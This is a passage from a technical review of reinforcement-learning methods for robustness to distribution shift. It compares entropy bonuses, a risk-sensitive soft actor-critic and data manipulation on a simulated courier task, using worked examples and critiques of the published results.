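α log( (1/S) Σ (d(s)/d̃(s))^(1/α) ) ≤ ε,

the average reward is at least

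exp( E_P[log r] + α(H(d) − log S) − ε ).

Suppose a courier divides its time evenly between two states, and a change in the dynamics shifts the split to one quarter and three quarters. With α = 1, the ratios d/d̃ of old to new time shares are 2 and 2/3, so ε must be at least log(4/3) = 0.288. If every step earns 1, the bound guarantees an average reward of at least exp(−0.288) = 0.75, while the courier actually earns 1. The bound is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the theorem because of the gap between 0.75 and 1.

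This bound excludes the changes that state entropy seems best suited to. If a wall cuts off a cell the agent used to visit, d̃(s) is 0 there and the ratio is infinite, so no finite ε covers the change. The logarithm also reduces the guaranteed return to zero in tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches its goal. Adding policy entropy at the same α leaves the set unchanged and weakens the guarantee. This doesn't prove that policy entropy makes an agent less robust, because Ashlag and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight.

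A penalty that does equal a worst case over dynamics has to take the rewards into account. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, derived one. If the transition probabilities out of a state can change by at most κ (measured as the length of the vector of changes), the penalty in that state is

κ × γ × ‖v‖ × ‖π(·|s)‖,

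where v lists the values of all the states. The rewards enter through v. On a five-by-five grid, calculating the worst-case value of one fixed policy took 0.02 seconds with this penalty and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method.

The penalty is practical only for small changes. With 25 states and γ = 0.99, the proof that the method converges requires κ below about 0.002, but closing a street can change a transition probability from 1 to 0. The penalty is also more conservative than necessary, because the set includes changes that make the probabilities no longer add up to 1. A courier paid by the hour would therefore still be penalised, although no real change in the dynamics could reduce its pay.

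### An almost even gamble

An agent can have bad luck even when the dynamics don't change. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any α, any fraction c of worst outcomes and any amount M, there is an environment where the entropy-regularised agent's CVaR is lower than the ordinary agent's by M. This holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

A small example shows how. The courier can take a job that always earns 10, or a gamble that loses 90 with probability 0.1 and wins 21 otherwise. The gamble earns 9.9 on average, so an ordinary agent always takes the safe job. With a policy-entropy bonus and α = 1, the courier takes the gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475, because the averages are nearly equal. Its overall chance of losing 90 is then 4.75%. The worst tenth of its outcomes consists of these losses and 5.25 percentage points of safe jobs, so its CVaR at c = 0.1 is

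(0.0475 × −90 + 0.0525 × 10) / 0.1 = −37.5.

Raising both stakes while keeping the gamble's average at 9.9 makes the CVaR as bad as one likes.

| Loss (probability 0.1) | Win (probability 0.9) | CVaR, ordinary agent | CVaR, with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 10 | −37.5 |
| 900 | 111 | 10 | −422 |
| 9,000 | 1,011 | 10 | −4,270 |

The bonus reduces the average return by only about 0.05 in every row, so a designer who checked just the averages would miss the problem. A state-entropy bonus would favour the gamble slightly more, because the gamble's two outcomes give the courier more states to visit.

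The ordinary agent avoids the gamble here only because the safe job has the higher average. If the gamble's win rises to 21.2, its average becomes 10.08 and the ordinary agent takes it every time, which gives a CVaR of −90. The entropy-regularised agent still takes the safe job almost half the time, and its CVaR is −42.0. The theorem therefore shows that entropy bonuses don't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are, so they can lower or raise risk by accident. It doesn't show that they usually raise it.

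Massiani and colleagues' finding that a larger α kept agents away from cliffs is compatible with this, because a cliff reduces the entropy available to a safe agent, whereas the gamble does not. Taking only the most likely action at test time would help in the original example, where that action is the safe job, but it would make the courier gamble every time once the win rose to 21.2.

### Walls and scattered obstacles

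Ashlag and colleagues compared the bonuses in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments. Their agents trained on an empty eight-by-eight grid, starting in the top-left corner and earning a reward of 1 only for reaching the bottom-right corner. One group had no bonus, one had a policy entropy bonus, and one had a state entropy bonus with some policy entropy to keep training stable. For each bonus, the researchers chose the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the training task by less than 5%. They trained with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

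| Change after training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A wall of six cells in a line | State entropy did clearly better than policy entropy or no bonus |
| Seven blocked cells scattered at random | Both bonuses helped, with policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Both bonuses helped, with state entropy ahead |

The results fit the intuition about lanes and streets. An agent that strays slightly from its usual route can step past a single blocked cell, but it needs experience of a different route to get round a wall.

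Ashlag and colleagues also placed a similar barrier across the puck's usual path in Pusher, a simulated puck-pushing task like the one Eysenbach and Levine used. Agents with state entropy again succeeded substantially more often than those with only policy entropy. Their success rate rose with the state-entropy coefficient, then levelled off.

In the earlier test, policy entropy alone was often enough to get the puck round the barrier. The two results are compatible. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with standard reinforcement learning and did not test state entropy. The later study used PPO and capped the loss of reward on the training task. Policy entropy may need a larger coefficient than that cap allowed before it produces substantially different routes.

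The state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy bonus, so their success could have come from the combination. To check, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for two million more steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell considerably, but it performed about as well in the changed environment as before. Policy entropy therefore seems to have helped with training more than with robustness.

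With state entropy, unlike policy entropy, the designer also has to choose which features of the state to count. In MiniGrid these were the agent's position and direction, and in Pusher the position of the puck, which is what a barrier restricts. An agent rewarded for varying the angles of its arm might have learned many ways to move the arm while pushing the puck along the same path. The designer therefore has to guess what kind of variety will be useful, even without having to predict where the barrier will be.

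### How many episodes to compare

An agent can calculate its policy entropy directly from its action probabilities, but it has to estimate state entropy from the states it visits. The method in these experiments measures the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbour in a batch of episodes. States far from their neighbours lie in sparsely visited regions and receive a larger bonus.

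This estimate needs a lot of data when the state has many dimensions. With n rollouts and D dimensions, its error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), compared with n^(−1/2) for the average return. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts if D = 2, but about a thousand times as many if D = 10. Measuring only the puck's two coordinates therefore requires much less data.

Estimating entropy from too few rollouts can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a grid is two cells high and six cells wide, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the top row. A direct route visits 6 cells, while a zigzag visits all 12. If each estimate uses a single rollout, the direct route scores log 6 = 1.79 and the zigzag scores log 12 = 2.48. The agent therefore earns the largest bonus by taking the same zigzag every time, and an obstacle anywhere on the grid would block that route. Comparing many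 rollouts corrects this, because an agent that always repeats one route no longer looks varied.

The Pusher results show the same weakness. Ashlag and colleagues kept the batch at 32 rollouts and split it into groups of different sizes, estimating entropy separately within each group and retuning the coefficient each time. With small groups, the state-entropy agents could do worse against the barrier than agents with only policy entropy. Their performance on the training task hardly changed, so a designer would have missed the problem without testing in a changed environment.

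### Same size, different shape

The two bonuses differ in the shape of change they protect against, so the most useful test would vary the shape and hold the size fixed. The MiniGrid experiment comes close, since a wall of six cells and seven scattered cells block similar amounts of the grid. One bonus did better with the wall and the other with the scattered cells. But the experiment compares only two kinds of layout, and a wall usually forces a longer detour than scattered cells do.

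A better test would block six cells every time and arrange them as six single cells, three pairs, two rows of three or one wall, using only layouts whose shortest remaining route has the same length. It should allow both bonuses the same loss on the training task, at several levels besides 5%, and give state entropy enough rollouts. If shape matters, the advantage of state entropy should grow as the blocked cells join up. If the advantage disappears once the detours are equally long, the original wall was probably just a harder obstacle. If the advantage is the same on every layout, it must come from something other than the shape of the change, such as better exploration during training.

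## Does the working risk-sensitive algorithm penalise the right risk?

Risk aversion is supposed to prepare an agent for a world in which the bad outcomes it met in training become more common. For the courier, bad outcomes come mostly from the parcels, which may appear in far corners or not at all. Enders and colleagues built the entropic risk measure into soft actor-critic, and their algorithm copes better with shifted demand than the ordinary version. However, its critic penalises the randomness in the courier's own actions, and treats bad luck with the parcels almost exactly as an ordinary critic would.

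### From the objective to a critic

The algorithm starts from the entropic value of the whole discounted return, with the entropy bonus included:

max over π of (1/β) log E[ exp( β × Σ over t of γ^t (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t))) ) ].

An ordinary critic can learn from single steps because the right-hand side of its Bellman equation is an average. Each stored step gives a noisy estimate of that average, and the noise cancels over many steps. The entropic objective instead takes the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of that quantity.

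To get rid of the logarithm, Enders and colleagues define an exponentiated action value, Q̄(s, a) = exp(β × Q(s, a)), and derive a Bellman equation for it:

Q̄(s, a) = E[ exp( βr + βγα H(π(·|s′)) ) × Q̄(s′, a′)^γ ].

This is a plain average over next states and next actions, so single steps are enough to estimate it. In practice the method failed. Training looked reasonable at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 and at negative values the courier learned never to move. Enders and colleagues suspect numerical trouble from learning Q̄ in place of Q. This is plausible because at β = −2, action values of 5 and 6 become 0.000045 and 0.000006, which a squared-error loss can hardly tell apart. At β = 0.01 they become 1.051 and 1.062, which are also close together.

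The version that works takes the logarithm of both sides and learns Q itself:

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log E[ exp( β( r + γ( α H(π(·|s′)) + Q(s′, a′) ) ) ) ].

The average still runs over next states and next actions. The program knows the probabilities of the five actions, so it can calculate that part exactly. For the next state it has only the one in the replay buffer, and it uses that one alone. The critic then minimises the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target

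y = r + γα H(π(·|s′)) + (1/β) log Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) exp( βγ Q(s′, a′) ).

In ordinary soft actor-critic the last term is γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′). The rest of the algorithm is the same, including the actor's loss, the replay buffer and the pair of critics. Both versions need about the same number of samples and amount of computing time to train.

The log-sum-exp in the target can overflow, so the published formula subtracts the largest action value before exponentiating and adds it back afterwards. This works for positive β, but for negative β the lowest action value produces the largest exponential, so subtracting the lowest would be safer. The choice probably made no difference at β = −2, where 32-bit arithmetic would overflow only if action values differed by more than about 44.

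### Two approximations

The derivation replaces E[X^γ] with (E[X])^γ, assuming that γ is close to 1. The exact equation for the whole return needs a risk parameter that decays as βγ^t. With γ = 0.99, this parameter would shrink from −2 to −0.27 over a 200-step episode, but the approximate equation keeps it fixed. The algorithm therefore targets step-by-step risk, which is defensible.

The other approximation assumes that β is close to 0 and replaces E[exp(βX)] with exp(βE[X]). Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that this sets the entropic value equal to the average. It therefore drops the variance term, (β/2) × Var[X], which makes the objective risk-sensitive. Enders and colleagues need this approximation to prove that each update improves the policy, because their critic uses the entropic value while their actor still maximises the ordinary average of Q over its actions, plus the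 entropy bonus.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, α = 0.5, and the policy always takes the first. The actor's update changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, which raises the average plus the bonus from 1 to 1.06. By the critic's measure, the old policy is worth 1, while the new one is worth 1.06 at β = −0.1, just under 1 at β = −1 and 0.90 at β = −2. The update therefore makes the policy worse by that measure at β = −2, the setting that gave the algorithm's best results under shifted demand.

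Setting β = −2 also imposes a substantial penalty on risk in this task. The program divides rewards by their standard deviation. A courier that delivers on one step in ten and moves on the others receives rewards of 14 and −1, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so β = −2 corresponds to −0.44 in the original units. With that β, a 50% chance of an extra 15 is valued at about 1.6, although its average is 7.5. The same setting penalises risk more heavily early in training. If only one step in a hundred brings a delivery, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the effective β is −1.3.

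The theorem is about β near zero, so these examples don't refute it. They also matter less later in training, because Enders and colleagues set α to zero after 800,000 of 2 million steps. Without an entropy bonus, the actor does best by taking the action with the highest value, which maximises both the average and the entropic value.

### One next state at a time

The more serious problem comes from the single next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal odds, the policy is deterministic, β = −1, and there is no immediate reward or discounting. The correct entropic value is

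−log( 0.5 × e^(−10) + 0.5 ) = 0.69.

The critic never computes this average. With a deterministic policy, the sum over a′ has only one term, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and β cancels. The target is 10 on half the visits and 0 on the other half. Minimising squared error gives their mean, 5, which is the risk-neutral value. More data won't change this, because each new target is also either 10 or 0.

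If the same even chance comes from the agent's own next action, the sum has two terms and the critic gets the answer right.

| Source of the even chance of 10 or 0 | Correct value | Value the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The environment's next state | 0.69 | 5 |

These values are calculated from the published loss, not measured. The actual runs used a Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 2 and linear beyond that, so "average" is approximate. In the even gamble, every estimate from 2 to 8 minimises the Huber loss. If the good state has probability 0.9, the correct value is 2.30 and the average is 9, but the Huber loss is minimised at 9.78, so it gives a rare bad outcome even less weight than an ordinary average does.

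In the grid with 25 delivery zones, waiting in the first column suits the current demand and waiting in the second suits even demand. To measure what the courier loses, we count 1 for each east–west move to the next parcel and ignore everything after that parcel.

| Cost of reaching the next parcel | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Correct entropic value, β = −1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
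| Single-sample critic, deterministic policy, β = −1 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

A correctly risk-averse courier gives more weight to the occasional long walk, so it moves to the second column once β is below about −0.51. If demand evened out, it would be better placed there than in the first column, even though it never trained on different demand. With a deterministic policy, the single-sample critic instead keeps the courier in the first column at every β.

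The dual form of the entropic measure identifies the adversary that this critic does prepare for. The last term of its target equals

min over π′ of { γ Σ π′(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) + KL(π′‖π)/|β| }.

This adversary shifts the courier's action probabilities towards worse actions and incurs a penalty for each change, but it has no control over the parcels. Osogami's theorem, which linked risk aversion to robustness, requires an adversary that alters the transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover this algorithm.

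### Why the algorithm may work anyway

Enders and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the average over next states with a sample gives a biased estimate, but they use the sample anyway and report that the algorithm performs well. Its performance is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the results because the derivation is loose. It does not explain why the altered critic helps, and aversion to unlucky demand is now a weak explanation.

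One possibility is that the courier learns to avoid situations in which its own mistakes would lose it a lot of reward. Suppose an exploring courier takes a wrong step with probability 0.1, and a parcel three blocks away will disappear in exactly three steps, so the courier reaches it in time with probability 0.73. If the reward is 9 for success and −3 for failure, the attempt yields 5.7 on average, but its entropic value at β = −0.44 is about −0.1. The risk-sensitive critic would therefore steer the courier towards parcels that leave it time to spare. This habit could also help in a town with different demand, much as Massiani and colleagues found that an entropy bonus kept agents away from cliffs.

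This effect should fade as the policy becomes deterministic, but perhaps slowly. If a policy still has a 0.01 probability of taking an action that is worse by 2, the average falls by only 0.02, while the entropic value at β = −2 falls by 0.21.

Another possibility is that the change makes training more reliable. The algorithm also outperformed the ordinary version on the training distribution, and Enders and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes similar gains to reduced variance. The new target is never higher than the ordinary one for the same action values and policy, and it gives less weight to actions the critic overrates. This extra pessimism might help for the same reason a second critic does.

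The results of combining the algorithm with a permanent entropy bonus fit the first explanation. None of the combinations that Enders and colleagues tried beat the best results of either method alone, and some runs with a strong bonus ended far below a simple greedy rule. One would expect this if the bonus pushes the courier to act at random and the critic then lowers its value estimates for every state because of that randomness. But too much regularisation of any kind could have produced the same pattern, so the results support this explanation only weakly.

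### Learning the right value from single steps

A critic can learn the correct entropic value from one next state at a time if the loss changes. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, use a measure of discrepancy from signal processing. With δ for the current estimate minus the sampled target, and β negative, their loss is

(1/β²) × E[ exp(|β|δ) − |β|δ − 1 ].

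Setting its derivative to zero gives E[exp(|β|δ)] = 1, and solving this for the estimate gives exactly the entropic value of the target. In the even gamble, an estimate of 0.69 is 9.31 too low on half the visits and 0.69 too high on the other half. The exponentials are close to 0 and 2, which average to about 1, so the estimate stays where it is.

This loss is close to the squared error when errors are small. It depends only on δ, so adding a constant to all the values doesn't affect learning. Udovichenko and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier losses for the same objective on financial problems and a combinatorial task. Large overestimates could still cause problems, because at β = −2 an estimate that is 5 too high produces a gradient of about 11,000, compared with 5 for half the squared error.

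Granados and Pacheco (2026) return to the exponentiated value in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* and try to make it learnable. Their network outputs x, an estimate of βQ, and they minimise the squared difference between e^x and e^y, where y = βr + γx′ and x′ is the estimate for the next state. The loss now averages exponentials over next states, so its minimum is at the correct value, which is 0.69 in the even gamble. The policy is deterministic, so nearly all the risk the critic measures comes from the environment.

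The gradient contains the factor e^x(e^x − e^y), which can explode or vanish. Granados and Pacheco rewrite it as e^(x + max(x, y)) times a number between −1 and 1. In each batch, they subtract a common constant from all the exponents and then clip them at ±5. On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version learned the best policy at all four values of β tested, from −1 to 1, whereas learning the exponentiated value directly succeeded at only one.

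They then placed regions with random rewards in three simulated robot tasks. The noise had zero mean, so an agent maximising only average reward had no reason to avoid it. Over ten seeds per task, their agents mostly stayed out of these regions and earned returns comparable to other risk-averse methods. Enders and colleagues' critic would probably fail this test, because reward noise enters its target outside the logarithm and averages out.

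Subtracting a constant only rescales the update, but clipping can change the value it settles on. Suppose the even gamble at β = −1 shares a batch with a state worth 10. By the published formula, both outcomes of the gamble then exceed the upper limit and receive the same weight, so the update settles on 5, which is again the risk-neutral value. At β = −0.01, one of the settings for the robot tasks, clipping begins for states worth roughly 250 less than the best in the batch. The agents avoided noisy regions in those tasks, which shows that enough risk-sensitivity survived. Granados and Pacheco warn that their measures may not stabilise training everywhere and that β needs tuning for each task. They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training, so gains under distribution shift have not yet been shown.

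### A relaxed critic

Jonnalagadda and colleagues criticise Enders and colleagues directly: the log-sum-exp rewriting cures the numerical instability, but an unbiased estimate would still need several trajectories. Their own critic learns a model q of the next state and uses the inequality

log E_p[exp(V)] ≥ E_q[V] − KL(q‖p),

where p is the true distribution of the next state and V is β times its value. The right-hand side has no logarithm of an average. The two sides are equal when q is the tilted distribution, proportional to p × exp(V), which for a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad next states.

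But the algorithm fits q to the observed transitions by maximum likelihood, which pulls it towards p and not towards the tilted distribution. It also replaces the divergence, which it can't calculate without knowing p, by the log-probability that q gives to the observed next state. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove what happens when q reaches p. The critic performs ordinary risk-neutral learning with the reward

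βr − γ × (entropy of the next state).

They call the remaining error irreducible because more data, better features or a larger model would not remove it. It disappears only when the dynamics are deterministic, in which case the environment poses no risk to measure.

In the even gamble at β = −1, this critic's scaled value is −5 − 0.69 = −5.69, and dividing by β gives a value of 5.69. The correct value is 0.69, so the relaxed critic is slightly further off than the single-sample one. Dividing by a negative β turns the penalty on unpredictability into a bonus, a reversal that Jonnalagadda and colleagues note for continuous states. The bonus grows as β approaches zero. At β = −0.01, the risk-averse setting in several of their experiments, a fair coin toss would receive a bonus of 69.

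The agent's behaviour in those experiments did change with β. On CliffWalking, a grid in which the agent must walk past a cliff, the average path took 17.0 steps at β = −0.01, 15.5 at β = 0 and 15.0 at β = 0.01, and the risk-averse agent kept furthest from the edge. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so the differences must come from the agent's own random actions or from training. They are not evidence that the critic can measure risk in the environment.

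### Several next states per transition

Experiments on the delivery task could determine which risk matters if Enders and colleagues' critic had several next states for each stored step and averaged over them inside the logarithm. In the even gamble at β = −1, the average target would quickly approach the correct value as the number of next states increased.

| Next states per transition | Average target |
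|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 |

Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the bias of such an estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples and is always optimistic when β is negative.

The extra next states would be easy to generate here, because the courier's moves are deterministic and parcels arrive independently of its actions and of earlier arrivals. The program could combine the stored move with new parcels from other steps in the recorded data. Only the calculation of the target would need more computation.

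A fair comparison would tune β separately for each version, since −2 is a much stronger setting once the risk measure includes randomness in the parcels. It would also give ordinary soft actor-critic the same number of next states, because averaging over several makes any critic's targets less noisy. A third version could take the entropic value over next states and the ordinary average over the courier's actions. If that version coped best with shifted demand, aversion to bad luck with the parcels would be what helps, and the published algorithm would lack most of it. If the third version lost its advantage over ordinary soft actor-critic but the published algorithm did not, the published algorithm's gains would have to come from the courier's caution about its own mistakes or from steadier training.

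## The three remedies compared when demand shifts

The risk-sensitive critic may help even if it is unclear what it penalises. Enders and colleagues trained couriers on one map of demand and tested them on eleven others. They compared the risk-sensitive algorithm with data manipulation, a permanent entropy bonus and ordinary soft actor-critic.

### Twelve maps of demand

Each episode lasts 200 steps. The twelve maps differ only in the probability that a parcel appears in each cell, while the rewards and the time limit on waiting parcels stay the same. Nine of the maps are gradients, in which demand changes gradually across the grid. The other three are a uniform map, a map with three hot spots and an unstructured map. Every courier trains on the first gradient.

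For each map, Enders and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes of demand and used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They trained each agent with three random seeds, kept the version with the highest validation reward, and reported its average undiscounted return over the test episodes.

All the agents begin with an entropy bonus for exploration. After 800,000 of the 2 million steps, the plain and risk-sensitive agents drop it, while the entropy-regularised agents switch to a fixed α of up to 0.3 and keep it until the end. The risk-sensitive agents use β down to about −4. For data manipulation, each parcel in the training data has a given probability of moving to a cell drawn uniformly at random, and a plain agent trains on the result. Enders and colleagues redrew the data three times, trained three seeds on each version and averaged the three selected agents, so luck should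 affect these scores less than the others.

The network receives only the current state and keeps no record of earlier parcels, so a courier can't detect during an episode that the map has changed.

### A score relative to a greedy rule

Raw returns are hard to compare across maps because some maps offer more profit than others, so Enders and colleagues measure each agent against a simple greedy rule. A courier following this rule takes any parcel it is carrying straight to the depot. Otherwise it heads for the most profitable parcel it can reach in time, and changes course if a better one appears. If no parcel is worth fetching, it stays where it is. The rule makes no assumptions about where parcels tend to appear, so it doesn't become outdated when the map changes.

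An agent's score on a map is

(its return − greedy return) / (return of plain SAC trained on that map − greedy return).

Suppose the greedy rule earns 150 on some map, a plain agent trained on that map earns 160, and the agent under test earns 152. The agent under test then scores (152 − 150)/(160 − 150), or 20%. A score of 0% means the agent matched the greedy rule, and a negative score means it did worse.

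These percentages can make small differences in return look large. Enders and colleagues say that advanced algorithms usually beat greedy ones by only a few percentage points in related problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Enders, 2024) reports profits up to 5% above a greedy policy when a learned policy dispatched vehicles in simulations based on real taxi data. If the courier's margin over a greedy policy were also 5%, raising the score from 20% to 53% would add about 1.7% to its return, a modest improvement that could still matter to a large fleet.

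### Results on the training map and the shifted maps

| Agent | Training map | Average over the eleven shifted maps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 100% | about 20% |
| Risk-sensitive SAC | up to 114% | up to 53% |
| Permanent entropy bonus | falls as α rises | up to about 60% |
| Redrawn parcels | rises for small shares, then falls | about 60–80% with at least 40% redrawn |
| Plain SAC trained on each map | 100% | 100% |

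Plain SAC lost most of its advantage when demand shifted, but it still beat the greedy rule on average. Increasing risk aversion raised the score steadily until β reached −2. With stronger risk aversion, the agents still beat plain SAC at first, though less consistently, and then performance collapsed. Enders and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive caution and unstable learning. At strong settings, only some seeds reached a good policy, and keeping only the best of three seeds hides the failures.

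The entropy bonus showed a similar rise and fall under shift, but it lowered the score on the training map at every step. The score for data manipulation under shift instead stayed between about 60% and 80% for every share from 40% upwards.

The test maps suited this remedy. One of the eleven is the uniform map, which is what a courier trains on when all the parcels are redrawn. This explains little of the result, because if that courier scored 100% on the uniform map and 70% on average, it still averaged 67% on the other ten. But uniform demand is also roughly the average of a gradient and its mirror image, so moving the training data towards it brings the courier closer to many of the gradients at once. Redrawing parcels uniformly might help less if demand became concentrated in a single corner.

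Enders and colleagues write that risk aversion improved the plain agent's gain over the greedy rule by "up to 114 percentage points", but 114% must be the risk-sensitive agent's score, which makes the improvement 14 points. The plain agent scores 100% on the training map by definition, so an improvement of 114 points would take the risk-sensitive agent to 214%, and the plot's axis stops at 120%.

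Even so, it is surprising that a cautious agent earned more on familiar demand. The result also means that plain SAC trained on the right map is not the upper bound that Enders and colleagues take it to be. If a further 14% were available on every map, a score of 53% would be only 46% of the attainable gain.

Studies of inventory control also suggest that caution need not reduce average returns much on familiar demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a shop whose demand averages 3 units most of the time and 10 units a fifth of the time. One network learned the whole distribution of returns, and the shop chose its orders by either the average return or the average of the worst 5% of returns. Over ten seeds, the cautious choice raised the average of the worst 5% from −57.5 to −55.3 and the overall average from 34.9 to 36.4. The rise in the overall average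 is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes supply-chain studies in which a CVaR constraint greatly improved the worst outcomes, often with only a small loss on average. None of these results involved a shift in demand.

### How much could be luck

Enders and colleagues give one score per setting, and for the entropy bonus and risk aversion, each score comes from a single selected policy. If scores under shift varied with a standard deviation of 10 points when the whole procedure was repeated, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 14. The 33-point gap between plain SAC and the best risk-sensitive agent would then be hard to explain by chance, especially since several neighbouring values of β also beat plain SAC. The 7-point gap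 between risk aversion and entropy regularisation could easily be due to chance.

Averaging over the maps also hides the worst result, which a firm worried about the worst case would want to know. An average of 53% could mean 53% on every map, or 90% on eight maps and −46% on the other three.

### L2 regularisation and a combination

Enders and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the neural network. It seemed likely to help when the data changed, because it is commonly used to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. The plain agent already used a coefficient of 0.0001, because this worked best on the training map. Raising it to as much as 0.0003 did not improve robustness. The plot of scores under shift extends down to −100%, so some of these couriers probably did much worse than the greedy rule. With still larger coefficients, the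 courier learned never to move.

L2 regularisation may encourage the wrong kind of simplicity for this task. It discourages sharp changes in the network's output, but it does not train the courier on parcels in unfamiliar places or favour policies that would work there.

The unsuccessful combinations of risk aversion with a permanent entropy bonus used β = −2, −3 and −4.1. The weakest of these, −2, was already the best value without a permanent bonus. A weaker β with a small α might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

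Enders and colleagues also did not combine risk aversion with redrawn parcels. This pairing is more promising in theory, because varied training data would give a risk-averse agent more bad outcomes to guard against. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes something similar for robots. The agent trains in simulators drawn uniformly from the uncertainty set, with a critic that penalises overestimates more than underestimates and therefore learns values below the average. The randomisation exposes the agent to many environments, and the pessimistic critic is meant to improve the worst case. The courier might gain less from this combination, because its risk-sensitive critic largely ignores randomness in the parcels.

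### Where the 37% threshold comes from

To choose between entropy regularisation and risk aversion, Enders and colleagues compare weighted averages of the two scores, with weight w on the training map and 1 − w on the shifted maps. They compare α = 0.05 with β = −2 and find that risk aversion comes out ahead when w is at least 37%. The two remedies are level when

w × (risk aversion's lead on the training map) = (1 − w) × (entropy's lead under shift).

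Under shift, the entropy-regularised agent scored about 60% and the risk-averse agent about 53%, a difference of about 7 points. For their weighted averages to be equal at w = 0.37, the risk-averse agent must lead on the training map by 7 × 0.63/0.37, or about 12 points. For example, if the risk-averse agent scored 110% there, the entropy-regularised agent scored about 98%, and both weighted averages would be about 74%.

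The threshold is sensitive to small errors in these scores. It equals entropy's lead under shift divided by the sum of the two leads. If risk aversion's lead stayed at 12 points, the threshold would be 20% if entropy's true lead were 3 points and 50% if it were 12. Both values are plausible, because the comparison uses only one selected policy for each method.

A firm that expects familiar demand on 60% of days would do better to apply the weight w = 0.6 to actual returns than to the scores. The scores are shares of the available gain, which may differ between maps. A 10-point drop in score lowers the return by 2 on a map where learning adds 20, but by only 0.5 on a map where learning adds 5.

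### Is the risk-sensitive algorithm superior?

In their abstract and conclusion, Enders and colleagues call their algorithm superior to plain SAC and to both of the other remedies. The claim is well supported for plain SAC, which their algorithm outperformed both on the training map and under shift. Whether it outperforms entropy regularisation depends on w, as they acknowledge. The claim is weakest for data manipulation, which produced the most robust agents in the experiment. They argue that their algorithm offers a better trade-off between consistency and robustness than data manipulation and is more widely applicable.

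They didn't calculate the weighted average for data manipulation. Its score on the training map depends on how many parcels are redrawn, so the table below covers several possibilities. For each, it gives the weight on the training map above which risk aversion, which scores 53% under shift, would be the better choice.

| Risk aversion's lead on the training map | Redrawn data scores 60% under shift | 70% | 80% |
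|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 41% | 63% | 73% |
| 20 points | 26% | 46% | 57% |
| 30 points | 19% | 36% | 47% |

If redrawing lowers performance on familiar demand only slightly, only a firm that cares mostly about ordinary days would prefer risk aversion. If it lowers performance by 30 points, risk aversion is the better choice even for firms that give ordinary days much less weight. Neither remedy has the better trade-off for every firm, and Enders and colleagues say in their discussion that the choice depends on how one weighs consistency against robustness.

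The better argument for risk aversion is that it can be used when the designer cannot alter the training environment or does not know how to alter it usefully. It would therefore suit an agent that learns directly in a real town or in a simulator supplied by somebody else.

In the delivery task, however, both requirements of data manipulation were easy to meet. All the agents trained in a simulator that replayed sampled parcels, and moving some of those parcels needs no new tools. The courier's actions don't affect where parcels appear, so the altered demand stays consistent with whatever the courier does later. The method also used no special expertise. Enders and colleagues assumed that the shift was unknown and redrew the parcels uniformly, which gave the best robustness. Data manipulation would be at least as practical as risk aversion for the many dispatching and delivery firms that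 train on replayed demand.

A warehouse where low stock drives customers away would be a harder case. The firm's decisions then influence future demand, so redrawing orders at random could produce histories that would never happen. Risk aversion would still be simple to apply.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the shift

The scores of 53% and 60% are the best points on curves that Enders and colleagues drew using the shifted test maps. A firm preparing for an unknown change cannot draw such curves, so it must choose β, α or the share of redrawn parcels beforehand. The best settings for the courier may not suit another task.

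The obvious way to choose a setting is to keep whichever earns the most on current demand. With entropy regularisation, the firm would drop the permanent bonus, because every increase in α lowered the score on the training map, and end up with plain SAC and its 20% under shift. With data manipulation, it would redraw a small share of the parcels, probably less than the 40% needed for the best results. With risk aversion, it would choose a negative β, because nearly all the risk-averse settings beat plain SAC on the training map, and it would gain some robustness without doing worse on current demand. This is a stronger argument for the risk-sensitive algorithm than the 37% threshold, although the β that is best on current demand need not be −2.

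Alternatively, the firm could decide how much performance it will give up on current demand and use the strongest setting within that limit. Ashlag and colleagues did this with their entropy bonuses, allowing a 5% loss. A courier firm should apply the limit to the gain over the greedy rule. If that gain is 5% of the greedy return, losing 5% of the total return would eliminate it.

Such a limit would work poorly for risk aversion, because the score on the training map changes little until β is far too strong. The firm would go past −2 and stop close to the point of collapse. It could instead compare training runs with different random seeds. If some start to fail while others succeed, β is probably too strong, and the firm can see this without any shift in demand.

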